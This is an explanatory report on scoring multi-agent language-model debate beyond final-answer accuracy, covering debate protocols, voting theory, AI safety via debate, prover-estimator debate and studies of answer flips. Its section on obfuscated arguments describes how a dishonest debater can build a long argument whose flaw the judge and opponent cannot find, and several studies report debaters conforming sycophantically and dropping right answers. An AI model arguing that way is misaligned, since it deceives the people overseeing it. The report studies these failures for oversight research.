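# Evaluating reasoning quality in multi-agent debate beyond final answer accuracy

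## What a debate between language models produces and what can be scored

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called debaters, answer a question, read one another's responses and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote or a judge, which may be another model or a person, then decides the result. Several debaters may be copies of the same model. Researchers first used debate to get more accurate answers to mathematical and factual questions, and have since tried it on medical diagnosis, software security and fake-news detection. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, including 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although its search ended in July 2025.

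Most studies of multi-agent debate report how often the final answer was right. This is an outcome measure, a score computed from answers alone. A debate also produces arguments, and a process measure is a score computed from the reasoning in them or from the interaction between the models. How the debate runs determines which process measures are possible.

### The symmetric form

In a symmetric debate every debater has the same job. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that many later studies follow:

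1. Each debater answers the question alone and writes out its reasoning.
2. The software running the debate pastes the other debaters' responses into each debater's prompt and asks for an updated response.
3. The second step repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. If the debaters still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

"Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate" used three copies of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two rounds of debate in its main experiments. On grade-school math problems, a single copy got 77% right, a majority vote among copies that never communicated got 81%, and debate got 85%. Later studies attribute many such gains to the majority vote.

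In one debate that Du and colleagues print in full, two debaters had to count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One found the correct total, 595, at once. The other tried out values until it reached 225. In round two it correctly described how it had misread the number of emeralds, but used the misreading anyway and got 560. In round three it wrote that it agreed with 595, so the debate counts as correct when scored by final accuracy.

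### The judged form

Judged debate began as a proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) for how people could train AI systems whose work they could not check directly. Two debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

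"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge therefore sees only the line of argument the debaters chose to pursue, not every consideration for and against the two places.

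Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Let the judge be an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question $q$. If a single system offers an answer $x$ and $H$ checks it, together they can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which make up the class NP. If two debaters alternate statements, the form becomes $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots)$, which means that some opening statement exists such that, whatever the opponent replies, some further reply exists, and so on until $H$ accepts. With polynomially many statements and perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe to be much larger. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and the evidence on real judges is divided. In *Humans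 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate with a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, while weaker AI judges gained nothing comparable in most settings and sometimes got worse.

Many later studies keep the judge but drop the training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, which it calls adversarial debate. An affirmative debater proposes a solution, a negative debater offers a counter-solution, and the two exchange rebuttals. A judge then reads the transcript, the complete record of messages in order, and decides. Roles can also be complementary. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), a Constructor builds a case, an Auditor looks for errors and gaps in it, and a Synthesizer reads both and gives the result. On two of the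 three task types, essay scoring and factual questions, the Constructor and Auditor must not state a final answer, so there are no votes or changes of answer to count.

A symmetric debate works by letting debaters change their answers, but in the 2018 game, a debater that abandons its line of argument has lost. A change in a debater's answer between two rounds, called a flip, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the protocol.

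### What a debate leaves behind

In an invented symmetric debate, three debaters have two rounds to work out what a customer pays for an $80 coat after a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% sales tax.

In round one, debater A takes $20 off, adds 10% of the remaining $60 and gets $66, the correct answer. Debater B subtracts 10 from 25, takes 15% off $80 and gets $68. Debater C calculates the tax on the original price, adds that $8 to $60 and also gets $68. In round two, A keeps its answer. C cites A's point that the tax applies to the reduced price, recomputes and gets $66. B writes that it has reviewed the other solutions and agrees with $66. The vote is now unanimous for $66, but after round one the majority answer would have been $68.

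| What the debate leaves | In the coat debate | What a researcher can score |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | $66 | Match with the answer key |
| Each debater's answer in each round | 66, 68, 68, then 66, 66, 66 | Agreement and flips (here two, both from wrong to right) |
| Each message | Six messages, most containing a reasoning chain, the written steps behind an answer | Errors in the steps, support for the conclusion |
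| Transcript | All six messages in order | Who took up whose point, and which points dropped out |
| Summary | "All three agreed on $66, since tax applies to the reduced price" | Omissions (here the early majority for $68 and B's unexplained switch) |

Some designs produce more data to score. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), the debaters attach a confidence rating from 1 to 5 to every answer. Keramati and colleagues also record the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it generated.

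Only some debate designs include a summary. Motger and colleagues counted 151 distinct designs in the 141 studies they reviewed, and 21.9% of the designs had a summarizing role. Debaters receive summarized messages in 10.6% of the designs and word-for-word messages in 86.1%. When debaters read summaries, a researcher who scores the original messages is scoring text that the other debaters never saw.

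### Five meanings of reasoning quality

The phrase "reasoning quality" covers at least five properties, and a debate can do well on one and badly on the next.

Correctness of the steps is the narrowest of them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a reasoning chain valid when each step obeys the rules of its domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. B's subtraction of one percentage from another fails this test. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) has separate criteria for groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and a step can fail several at once. In the long reasoning traces examined in *ReasoningFlow* (2026), only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to an incorrect final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had backtracked, and the remaining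 6.0% contributed to a correct answer.

An argument can be free of false steps and still give its conclusion little support. B's second message contains no error, but the only reason it gives is that another debater had answered $66. Argumentation theorists call the missing quality cogency, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) breaks it into three questions: whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant to the conclusion, and whether they are enough to justify it. The paper treats effectiveness, the power to persuade an audience, as a separate dimension. Judged debate rewards effectiveness directly, but it rewards cogency only as far as the judge can recognize it.

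Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the model's answer. C's second message gives a good reason for switching, but we can't tell from its wording whether that reason caused the switch or whether C would have switched after seeing only the figure $66. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by intervention, which means changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. They distinguish faithfulness from validity because a chain of reasoning can accurately reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong.

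The next property, which this report calls compatibility of reasons, applies only to a group of messages. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three debaters that all correctly recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. One explains that the drug stimulates β1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. These explanations exclude one another, so at least two debaters are right about the treatment but wrong about why it works. Reasons can differ and still be compatible. B and C reached $68 by routes that look different but amount to the same calculation, 80 × (1 − 0.25 + 0.10).

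Finally, a debate can be judged on its conduct: whether debaters answer objections, keep relevant facts in play and change position for reasons. The usual taxonomy of argument quality covers part of this under "reasonableness", an argument's contribution to resolving a disagreement, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) combines that taxonomy with measures of deliberation. Conduct can be poor even when every debater reaches the same answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) documents debates that converge while losing facts and viewpoints. Another failure of conduct is conformity, adopting an answer because others hold it and not because of their reasons, and B's switch may be an example. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues gave debaters identical text, attributed either to another debater or to the receiving debater itself. The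 attribution substantially changed the text's influence, which is evidence that debaters respond to more than content.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Crossing the answer with the reasoning behind it gives four cases. "Sound" here means that the steps are correct and support the conclusion.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Take 25% off $80, add 10% of $60, answer $66 | The same working and the same $66, marked against a key that mistakenly lists $68 |
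| **Unsound reasoning** | Simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, answer 1/4 | Subtract 10% from 25%, take 15% off $80, answer $68 |

Accuracy gives the same score to both cells in each column. The top-right cell is for sound reasoning whose answer is marked wrong. Sound steps from true premises cannot lead to a false answer, but the answer key itself can be wrong. Nwadike and colleagues point to audits in which correcting ambiguous questions and wrong labels changed the ranking of models. Sound reasoning is more easily marked wrong in tasks without a single clear answer. For example, a debater may argue well for giving an essay 4 out of 6 when the human grader gave it 5.

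The fraction comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies single models and sorts correct answers with unsound reasoning into six kinds. One is numerical coincidence, as in cancelling the sixes. In another, the error does not affect the requested answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. A model may also generalize from a few cases, divide by a quantity without checking that it is not zero, or assume without proof that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral. The last kind, the "miracle step", is a jump to the correct result with no derivation. When the researchers made their small test model answer without any working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other kinds. They take this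 as a sign that the model had partly memorized the answers.

Stronger models less often reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 hard problems, the reasoning was unsound for 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems, since Mang and colleagues chose the 32 because their small model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered one correctly. The definition of unsound is also strict. A contestant's reasoning would count as unsound if they spotted a pattern and wrote down the right number, even if the competition asked only for numbers.

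### How debates end, and why accuracy became the default

Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 52.3% leave the final decision to the debaters collectively and 39.1% give it to a judge. Most of the rest combine the two or leave the matter open. For 97 designs the survey could also identify a definite rule for reaching the result:

| Rule | Share of 97 designs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
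| Consensus (debate continues until all agree, usually up to a cap) | 20.6% |
| A judge evaluates the arguments | 13.4% |
| Numerical scoring of responses | 10.3% |
| Vote weighted by, for example, confidence | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

Majority votes, consensus, weighted votes and averages together make up 76.3%. In those designs, the debaters may read one another's reasons closely, but the rule that decides the result uses only their answers, sometimes weighted.

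Bilgin and colleagues propose a newer rule of the same type, which stops a debate once the answers are concentrated enough. They compute the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of debaters giving answer $i$, and compare it with a threshold that rises with the number of debaters. In the coat debate, the entropy is 0.92 bits after round one, when the debaters are split two to one, and zero after round two. It would also have been zero if all three had settled on $68.

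The obvious way to grade a debate that ends in a single answer is to mark that answer. Debate research has made this easy by concentrating on general knowledge, mathematics and formal reasoning, where, as Motger and colleagues observe, correctness is easier to benchmark and gains are easier to quantify. Accuracy also allows a comparison with a single model, which produces an answer but no exchange. Judging reasoning takes far more work. Mang and colleagues used four annotators and had to discard four problems because the mathematics was beyond the annotators or the model's solution was too unclear to assess. Du and colleagues found the limits of marking answers early on, when they had debaters write biographies of computer scientists. They could not take a majority vote over biographies, so they had a language model grade the text against lists of known facts.

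Newer debate protocols are still evaluated by their final answers. In November 2026, Bilgin and colleagues tested several rules for choosing an answer, including one in which a judge scores every argument on eight qualities, such as factual grounding, sufficiency of the premises and handling of counterarguments, and chooses the answer with the best-scoring arguments. They compared this rule with voting on two measures, the accuracy of the final answer and the number of tokens generated.

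## Theory: how much a correct or agreed answer proves

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. It reasons soundly on 60% of them and always gets those right. On the other 40%, its reasoning is unsound and its answer is effectively a random guess, so it gets a quarter of those right. The model then answers 70% of the questions correctly, with 60 points from sound reasoning and 10 from luck, so about 14% of its correct answers (10 out of 70) follow unsound reasoning.

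More generally, if $s$ is the share of sound reasoning chains and $g$ is the chance that an unsound chain reaches the right answer, the unsound share of correct answers is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}.$$

If only 30% of the chains are sound, the share of correct answers that come from unsound chains rises from 14% to 37%, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder questions. Lucky guesses are rare when a question has no listed options, but $g$ can stay high if the model has memorized the answer. Mang and colleagues suspected that memorization explained their miracle steps. Debate can also raise $g$, because a debater can copy a correct answer without reasoning soundly itself.

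### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate. They compared a majority vote among five copies of a model before any debate with the vote after two, three or five rounds. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with the vote before debate and 73.8% with the best form of debate. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate scored higher than the vote on some benchmarks, such as professional medicine with Qwen, but voting accounted for most of the gain over a single model.

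To explain this, they model a debater's belief as a list of positive numbers $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(K)}$, one for each possible answer. The debater's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. To answer, the debater draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as parameters, then draws an answer from those probabilities, so the chance of each answer equals its share. After each round, the debater adds one to an answer's number for every debater, itself included, that gave that answer.

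An urn behaves in the same way. Put in three red balls for the correct answer and two blue balls for a wrong one, so that belief in the correct answer is 0.6. Three identical debaters each draw a ball, note its colour and put it back. Then add one new ball of the matching colour for each draw. The urn now holds eight balls, and there are four possible results:

| Correct answers drawn | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
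|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.750 |

Any one debate moves belief up or down, but the average of the new beliefs, weighted by probability, is still 0.6. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale: given everything so far, its expected next value equals its current value. The proof takes one line. If belief in the correct answer is $p$, the numbers add up to $S$ and the debater reads $n$ answers, then it expects $np$ of them to be correct, and its expected new belief is

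$$\frac{pS+np}{S+n}=p.$$

The result applies to the average debater, but the accuracy of the majority vote can still change. In the urn example, it falls from 64.8% before the exchange to 64.2% after it, because the same random draws have now influenced all three debaters, making them more likely to be wrong together.

The proof assumes that there is a finite list of possible answers and that a message affects its readers only through the answer it contains. It also assumes that every answer counts equally, so an excellent argument for $66 and a bare "$66" have the same effect. Finally, each debater's belief must equal the average belief of the debaters it reads. Identical debaters who all read one another meet this condition, but it may fail for three debaters in a line, where the two at the ends read only themselves and the middle one. Choi and colleagues give a case in which all three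 start with a belief of 1/2 in the correct answer and only the first answers correctly. Their beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, so the middle debater's belief of 0.40 no longer equals the average of all three, which is about 0.38.

Choi and colleagues report that the debaters' mean accuracy stayed essentially flat over the rounds, as the theorem predicts. However, one of their results is hard to reconcile with neutral drift. On arithmetic problems, single copies of Qwen got 81% right and the early vote got 99%, but the vote after three rounds of debate got 67%, so the debate seems to have lowered accuracy there.

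They also tested ways to favour correct answers during debate. In an oracle version, which could not be used in practice, a debater that reached the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. Practical versions, which steered debaters towards the majority answer, raised the five-round average across all benchmarks from 70.8% to at most 75.8%, still below the early vote's 76.9%.

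### When debate can beat a vote

Other theories let debaters respond to the content of a message. In 2024 Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, modelled a debater that looks for a latent concept $\theta$, an underlying idea that would explain both the question $x$ and the responses $z_1,\dots,z_n$ it has read:

$$P(\theta\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_n)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

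In the coat debate, two such concepts are a tax on the reduced price and a tax on the original price. Each response multiplies the weight of the concepts it fits, so enough similar responses can outweigh the question itself. If the models are identical, the chance that another round changes the leading concept falls to zero as the number of debaters grows. Each additional debater that holds a shared misconception lowers expected accuracy. Estornell and Liu suggest passing on only the most dissimilar responses and prove that this makes the debate less likely to settle on a misconception shared by at least half the debaters.

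*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to show that debate can beat the initial vote. The result requires a "correct seed", meaning at least one opening response that fits the true concept better than any other concept. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes this theory and the martingale result as compatible, since the first covers debates with a correct seed and the second covers symmetric ones. But a correct seed cannot fully explain the difference, because the urn model also allows one debater to start with the right answer, and belief still does not drift towards it. Debaters must also be able to recognize that the correct response fits the question better.

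In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this requirement explicit. They add a number $W$ to each answer's vote count to represent the evidence in its favour, measured in votes. Debate then increases belief in the correct answer only if that answer's share of the new evidence is larger than its current share of belief. In the coat debate, $66 had one vote after the first round and $68 had two. If the debaters had no prior preference, A's point about the reduced price had to be worth more than one extra vote for $66 to overtake $68.

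They also split debate's gain over the early vote into three parts:

- questions on which a minority had the right answer and debate recovered it;
- questions on which nobody had the right answer at first and debate found it;
- minus the questions that the vote had right and debate spoiled.

For example, suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions and a minority is right on another 15%. If debate recovers 40% of the minority's correct answers, accuracy rises by 6 points, and if it overturns 5% of the vote's correct answers, accuracy falls by 3.5. The net gain is 2.5 points, plus any new correct answers debate finds. Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary debate with a vote over 20 independent answers from Qwen3-4B at a matched budget. Debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. More than three-quarters of that difference came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where accuracy rose from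 30% to 50%, so the average is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

A debater's message can also convey confidence, which adds information beyond its vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the correct answer drifts upwards if debaters weight answers by confidence and confidence correlates with correctness. More varied opening answers raise the chance of success at the start but don't cause an upward drift in later rounds. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from each debater's private critique of what it has read, provided that training has aligned the critique with the truth. These proofs give sufficient conditions for debate to help, but whether a given model's confidence or critique tracks the truth must be tested empirically.

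Debaters can also help one another by knowing different things. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes an experiment in which forecasting models each received only part of the evidence before deliberating. Giving every model all the evidence hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate helps a judge most when it provides information the judge lacks. Copies of one model reading the same question have no private evidence, and *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) bases its theory on the assumption that a second message from a similar model adds little to the first.

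Researchers disagree about whether the martingale result extends to open-ended writing. Choi and colleagues argue that it can if one counts clusters of similar responses, and found that the quality of news summaries changed little over three rounds. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) counters that creative tasks have no finite list of answers and that quality scores do not update like vote counts. If so, the theorem does not apply to such tasks, and debate may or may not improve the writing.

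### How much agreement adds

Agreement is strong evidence for an answer when debaters make their mistakes independently. Two independent copies of the model from the start of this section are each right 70% of the time. If their wrong guesses spread evenly over the other three options, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. But in 27% of the cases where both are right, at least one of them guessed, so the chance that every chain behind a correct answer is sound falls from 86% with one copy to 73% with two.

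The classic result on agreement is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states that if voters choose independently between two options, and all are equally competent and better than chance, the majority becomes more accurate as voters join, approaching 100% accuracy. For example, if three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time.

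Debaters that share training data and habits of reasoning tend to fail on the same questions. If $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two debaters, $n$ debaters are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. The share of correct votes among $n$ independent voters has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Correlation multiplies that variance by $1+(n-1)r$, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent voters that would give the same variance.

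| Debaters | $r=0$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.11 |

Three debaters with a correlation of 0.9 therefore count as about 1.07 independent debaters. Adding more hardly helps, because *Odds Law* (2026) derives that the effective number can never exceed $1/r$. The paper also shows that if shared training makes each member of a group more likely to be wrong than right on a question, even a very large group will get it wrong. The problem extends to groups of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges from seven model families and found that they counted as about two independent judges.

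The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, and converting it into accuracy requires further assumptions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models three voters whose chance of being right varies from question to question but is the same for all three. In this model, if each voter is right 70% of the time and their correlation is 0.9, the majority is right just over 70.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% if they were independent.

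A high rate of agreement does not establish the correlation between errors that the formula uses, because three debaters who all reason soundly will also agree. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the effective number as $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers. On this estimate, any unanimous group counts as one voter, whether its members are all right or all share a mistake. Answers given after a debate are also a poor basis for the calculation, because the debaters have already read one another's responses.

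Unanimous answers can often be wrong. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), three votes from Llama 3.1 8B agreed on 127 of 300 questions that required combining several facts. The agreed answer was right 52% of the time before debate and 51% after. Debate helped on balance only where all three votes differed.

Disagreement can also carry information that a consensus removes. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that an ideal judge who sees only the points on which debaters agree can never do better than one who sees all their messages. The first judge does worse whenever the missing disagreements would have helped identify the right answer.

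### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Answers and agreement prove little, and checking the arguments in the transcript can also fail. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe having people debate physics questions by breaking each claim into subclaims and then arguing about one of them. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the flawed one. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

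One of their examples concerns RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. To deny that these factors exist, a dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and makes two claims, that no prime factor is smaller than $X$ and that none is larger. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that factors exist, so at least one claim must be false. But it can't say which one without knowing where the factors are, and no known method finds them efficiently. The dishonest debater can then split the range again and repeat the trick.

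Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build a dishonest argument of this kind, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support its answer. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Two had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out.

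Step-by-step scoring has limits when an argument is long. If one of 200 steps is false, 99.5% of the steps are sound, and a judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of checking the false one. Checking all 200 helps only if the checker can recognize the error. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would also flag about two steps in a flawless 200-step argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short enough or because overturning it would take many flaws. This greatly weakens the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With debaters limited to polynomial time, the corresponding class is MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check in full. Writing out the full proof is often impractical.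 *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's computation may be short while the version a human could check is too long to produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. It works as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states a probability for it.
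2. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate repeats with that subclaim, until the claims are simple enough for a human to judge.

In each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error. Before the last round, the protocol measures that error by comparing the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with what its new probabilities for the subclaims imply. In the last round, it uses the human's judgement instead.

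Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover argues for that subclaim in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

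Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for any prover, however dishonest, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low using limited extra computation. Completeness means that an honest prover can earn a good reward against any estimator, but this requires two assumptions, provability and stability. Provability means that the prover can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some modest number $\rho$.

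The claim that most studies found a drug effective is stable if two-thirds of them did, because a few bad studies would not reverse the majority. The paper calculates $\rho=4$ for this claim. For a ten-step proof that fails if any step fails, $\rho$ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the recursion depth. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the proof, which would make the training signal much harder to detect. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrects it.

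The proof for the estimator shows that a suitable one exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so training would have to find one by other means. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. Both guarantees concern expected rewards, and the soundness guarantee also averages over questions, so the reward in a single debate cannot show that the reasoning in its transcript is correct. A low reward doesn't show that an argument is wrong either, since the protocol also rejects correct arguments that are unstable. For mathematical subclaims, where one false step can invalidate the conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

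## Counting how debaters' answers change from round to round

With an answer key and every debater's answer from each round, a researcher can measure part of how a debate went without reading the messages. From one round to the next, an answer can stay right, stay wrong, go from right to wrong, or go from wrong to right. In the coat debate, A stays right while B and C go from wrong to right. A program can count these outcomes, which avoids the cost and errors of a grader judging the arguments.

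### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) counted how often debaters changed their answers in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered questions on common sense, general knowledge and grade-school mathematics, then debated for two rounds. Most debaters that began with a wrong answer never corrected it. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right, and debaters were more likely to abandon a right answer in the second round than in the first.

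Wynn and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the majority vote for ten groups of debaters on three benchmarks. It fell after debate in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on common sense. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, came when one Llama and two Mistral debaters answered the general-knowledge questions. Many of the other changes were within the standard errors of about two points, and six of the ten groups improved on mathematics.

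A debater was most likely to drop a right answer when no other debater shared it. This looks like conformity, but disagreement is also evidence of a mistake, so it can be sensible for a debater to reconsider. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter conformity by promising the debaters a payoff for every correct answer and telling them to maximize their payoff. Changes from right to wrong answers did not fall significantly, and in many cases they rose.

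Flip counts show whether accuracy went up or down, but they are a poor measure of how well debaters revise because they depend on how many answers were right and wrong at the start. GPT-4o-mini working alone got 93.2% of the mathematics questions right, so a group of such debaters starts with about 14 right answers for every wrong one. Even if each wrong answer were ten times as likely to flip as each right one, the group would lose more right answers than it gained.

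### Debates in which someone starts with the right answer

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, look only at debates in which the debaters disagree at first and at least one of them is right. Their disagreement collapse rate is the share of these debates that end with at least one debater wrong. In five-round debates on common-sense questions, the rate was 86.4% with two copies of Llama 3.3 70B and 49.4% with three.

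Despite its name, the collapse rate counts debates that end in disagreement as well as those in which debaters give in to a wrong answer. A debate that ends with two debaters right and one wrong counts as a collapse, even though a majority vote would get it right. So does a debate in which two debaters both hold their ground. If a judge picks the answer, no disagreement can remain, and the rate counts only wrong decisions. For pairs of Qwen3-32B debaters, the rate on common-sense questions was 81.7% without a judge and 41.3% with one, while accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 86.7%. Part of the drop in the collapse rate therefore comes from no longer counting unresolved disagreements.

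Yao and colleagues also measure the negative agreement rate, which they describe as how often a debater abandons a right answer during a disagreement. Their printed formula differs slightly, counting how often a disagreement with at least one right debater leads to a round in which no debater is right. Across their common-sense experiments, this rate had a correlation of 0.90 with a sycophancy score, which rates how much a debater echoes others without reasoning for itself.

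The sycophancy score can't be calculated from answers alone, because GPT-5-mini assigns it by reading the messages. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5-mini's instructions list changing a response to match other debaters, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy. A debater that swaps a right answer for a popular wrong one will therefore tend to do badly on both measures.

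A more direct test varied the debaters' instructions over eight levels, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. On common-sense questions, pairs of Qwen debaters did worst when both were peacemakers, but accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across all the combinations. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 points, for a Llama debater paired with a Qwen debater on MMLU Pro, a harder test of general knowledge.

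### Right answers that the group does not give

A group can also vote for a wrong answer when at least one debater has the right one. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) call the share of questions on which at least one debater is right "oracle accuracy". The group would reach this accuracy if it chose a correct debater's answer whenever there was one. The "oracle gap" is oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the group's vote.

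In each group, ten copies of one model answered alone in round one and then revised their answers twice, with each debater reading the other nine responses before each revision. One benchmark was GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school word problems with large, unusual ones. In the last round, at least one Ministral-3-8B debater had the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the group's answer was right on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points.

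To find out how much of this was due to debate, Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran an independent-reflection control, in which the same models revised for the same number of rounds without seeing one another:

| Model on GSM-Hard | Condition | At least one debater right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Debate | 53.0% | 20.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Revising alone | 67.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Debate | 64.5% | 58.8% |
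| Qwen2.5-7B | Revising alone | 70.3% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Debate | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Revising alone | 54.7% | 41.0% |

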